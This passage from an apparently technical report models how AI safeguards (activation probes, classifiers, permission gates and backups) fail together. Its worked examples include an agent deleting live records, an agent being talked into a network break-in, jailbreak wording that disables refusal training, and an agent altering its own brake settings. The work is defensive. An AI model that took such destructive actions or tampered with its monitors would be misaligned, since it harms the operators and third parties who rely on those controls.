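A comparison on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges gives better evidence that the probe adds something. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4 percent of successful attacks, nearly matching the Haiku classifier. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it, which inflates the results a little, but equal weights did almost as well. This result and the earlier comparison of how the classifiers rank exchanges are good evidence that the probe and the classifier miss partly different attacks.

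How much a company gains from the differences between two such safeguards depends on how it connects them. Suppose a probe with a low threshold misses 20 of 1,000 harmful exchanges, and a classifier would miss 10 percent of any group. If either can block an exchange, only about 2 get past both. If the classifier checks only what the probe flags and makes the final decision, it misses 98 of the 980 harmful exchanges it receives, so 118 get through in total. Anthropic's weighted score does better than this simple sequence because the probe's score still counts toward the final decision, but no second stage can catch exchanges that the probe never flagged. Running the classifier only on flagged exchanges saves compute, since they are a small share of the traffic.

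### The database example worked through

Suppose the agent would attempt one unauthorised deletion of live records a year if it had no brake. Three safeguards stand between the attempt and permanent loss:

- An internal brake fails one time in ten when it is in working order. In 30 percent of attempts, whatever led to the attempt has also disabled the brake.
- A permission gate fails one time in a hundred, because someone has given the agent's account too many rights.
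- A backup fails one time in ten, because it is incomplete or out of date.

If the company treats the brake as independent, it calculates 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001. If it allows for the shared failures, the brake's failure rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 by the earlier formula. If it gives the brake no credit, that failure rate is 1.

| Treatment of the brake | Brake's failure rate | Permanent losses per year | Equivalent to one in |
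|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Shared failures included | 0.37 | 0.00037 | 2,700 years |
| No credit | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

If the company ignores the shared failures, its estimate of the loss rate is nearly four times too low. Whether this matters depends on its target. If it accepts one loss in 1,000 years, the gate and the backup are sufficient without the brake. If it wants no more than one loss in 5,000 years, it would approve the system assuming independence and miss its target by almost half.

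Shared failures between the external layers can do as much damage. Suppose that in one in five gate failures, the agent is using an administrator's token that also lets it erase the backup, as happened in effect at PocketOS. The backup's failure rate after a gate failure is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Even with the brake, the expected rate of loss is 1 × 0.37 × 0.01 × 0.28 = about 0.001 a year, the same as with no brake and a properly separate backup. Moving the backup to an account that no such token can reach would therefore reduce expected losses about as much as the brake does, and it is probably easier to do and verify.

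### When a person asks for the harm

The same calculation gives a different result if, once a year, an employee asks the agent to break into a competitor's network. The company's backup doesn't help, because restoring the company's own records can't undo a break-in elsewhere. The permission gate is now a rule that blocks the agent's connections to unapproved addresses, and it again fails one time in a hundred.

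Refusal training fails on one in ten plainly worded requests. In a share *s* of requests, the requester has found wording that disables it. The company can also add a probe, whose miss rate is taken from Karne's figures for an attention probe. That probe missed 6 percent of all directly worded requests and 32 percent of those that the model answered.

| Safeguards credited | Break-ins per year |
|---|---|
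| Gate only | 0.01 |
| Gate and refusals, *s* = 0.3 | 0.0037 |
| Gate and refusals, *s* = 0 | 0.001 |
| Gate, refusals with *s* = 0.3, and probe at its overall miss rate of 0.06 | 0.0002 |
| Gate, refusals with *s* = 0.3, and probe at its conditional miss rate of 0.32 | 0.0012 |

The gate alone leaves ten times as much risk as the gate and backup did in the deletion scenario, so the company has more reason to invest in internal brakes. An analyst who used the probe's overall miss rate would underestimate the risk more than fivefold. All these figures are for a single request, so someone who can keep rewording it will have a higher chance of success.

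An external control can stop being an independent layer when the request comes from an insider. Suppose an employee with the right to delete live records asks the agent to destroy them once a year. If the gate checks the employee's rights, it lets the command through every time. The refusal training and the backup still work, each failing one time in ten, so the expected rate is 1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 losses a year. If the employee can erase the backup too, only the refusal training is left, and the rate rises to 0.1. An approval check would help only if somebody other than the requester had to approve. This requirement applies the process industry's rule about operators to the person giving the orders.

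### Design rules

These calculations and the evidence on how brakes fail support a few rules for combining the two kinds of safeguard.

The company should keep both the decision to block a command and the blocking itself outside the model wherever it can. A probe has to read the model's activations, but ordinary software can compare the reading with a threshold and make the database server hold the command. Asking the model to reconsider, or steering it towards a refusal, makes the response depend on the model again. The software also needs a safe way to stop the agent. For changing systems, the ISO/IEC guidance describes monitors that act while the system can still reach a safe state. Interrupting the agent halfway through moving records could leave some of them in neither place, so the server should complete or undo each operation as a whole. If the probe times out, the server should hold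 a deletion but let a harmless query proceed.

The brake's settings need the same protection as the gate. A coding agent can edit files and run commands, so it can change a threshold or steering strength stored in a file it can reach. The company should keep these settings, the probe's weights and the stored test examples in an account where neither the agent nor the people who fine-tune it can change them alone. The IEC 61511 rule on programming access has the same purpose.

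The company should run every safeguard on the same harmful cases and record each one's verdict, even when an earlier layer would have stopped the case. Yang's results show that separate tests can hide how much a safeguard adds to the others. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the fixed rules' miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7 percent of dangerous actions but caught a few that the judges had let through.

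The tests also need cases with known correct answers. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, models that share a consistent error don't contradict each other, so agreement between two safeguards can mean that both are wrong. The company has to decide in advance whether referring an action to a person counts as stopping it, because that choice reversed five conclusions in Yang's study.

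A company should retest the brake after any update to the model, because fine-tuning often damaged frozen probes and thresholds. It should also retest an external classifier after each update, since the classifier is itself a model. The company may not know that the classifier has changed. Yang requested one version of a judge and received another in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field recording which model had answered. The company should log that field for every call and treat the classifier as untested whenever the value is unexpected.

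Where the harm would be severe, the external layers should meet the target without the brake. In the deletion scenario, a second backup with another provider, under separate credentials, might reduce the chance that no usable copy survives from 0.1 to 0.01. The gate and the backups alone would then limit permanent losses to 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, which meets the target of one in 5,000 years. The company would still meet its target if the brake's shared-failure fraction turned out to be 0.8 instead of 0.3.

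Gates and backups can't protect against a harm that consists of words. The developer can instead add a separately trained classifier alongside the brake, restrict who may use the model, or leave dangerous knowledge out of its training. If those measures can't reduce the risk enough without the brake, the safety case depends on the brake, which nobody can yet assure to the standard of an ordinary protection layer. The developer may then have to withhold that use of the model.
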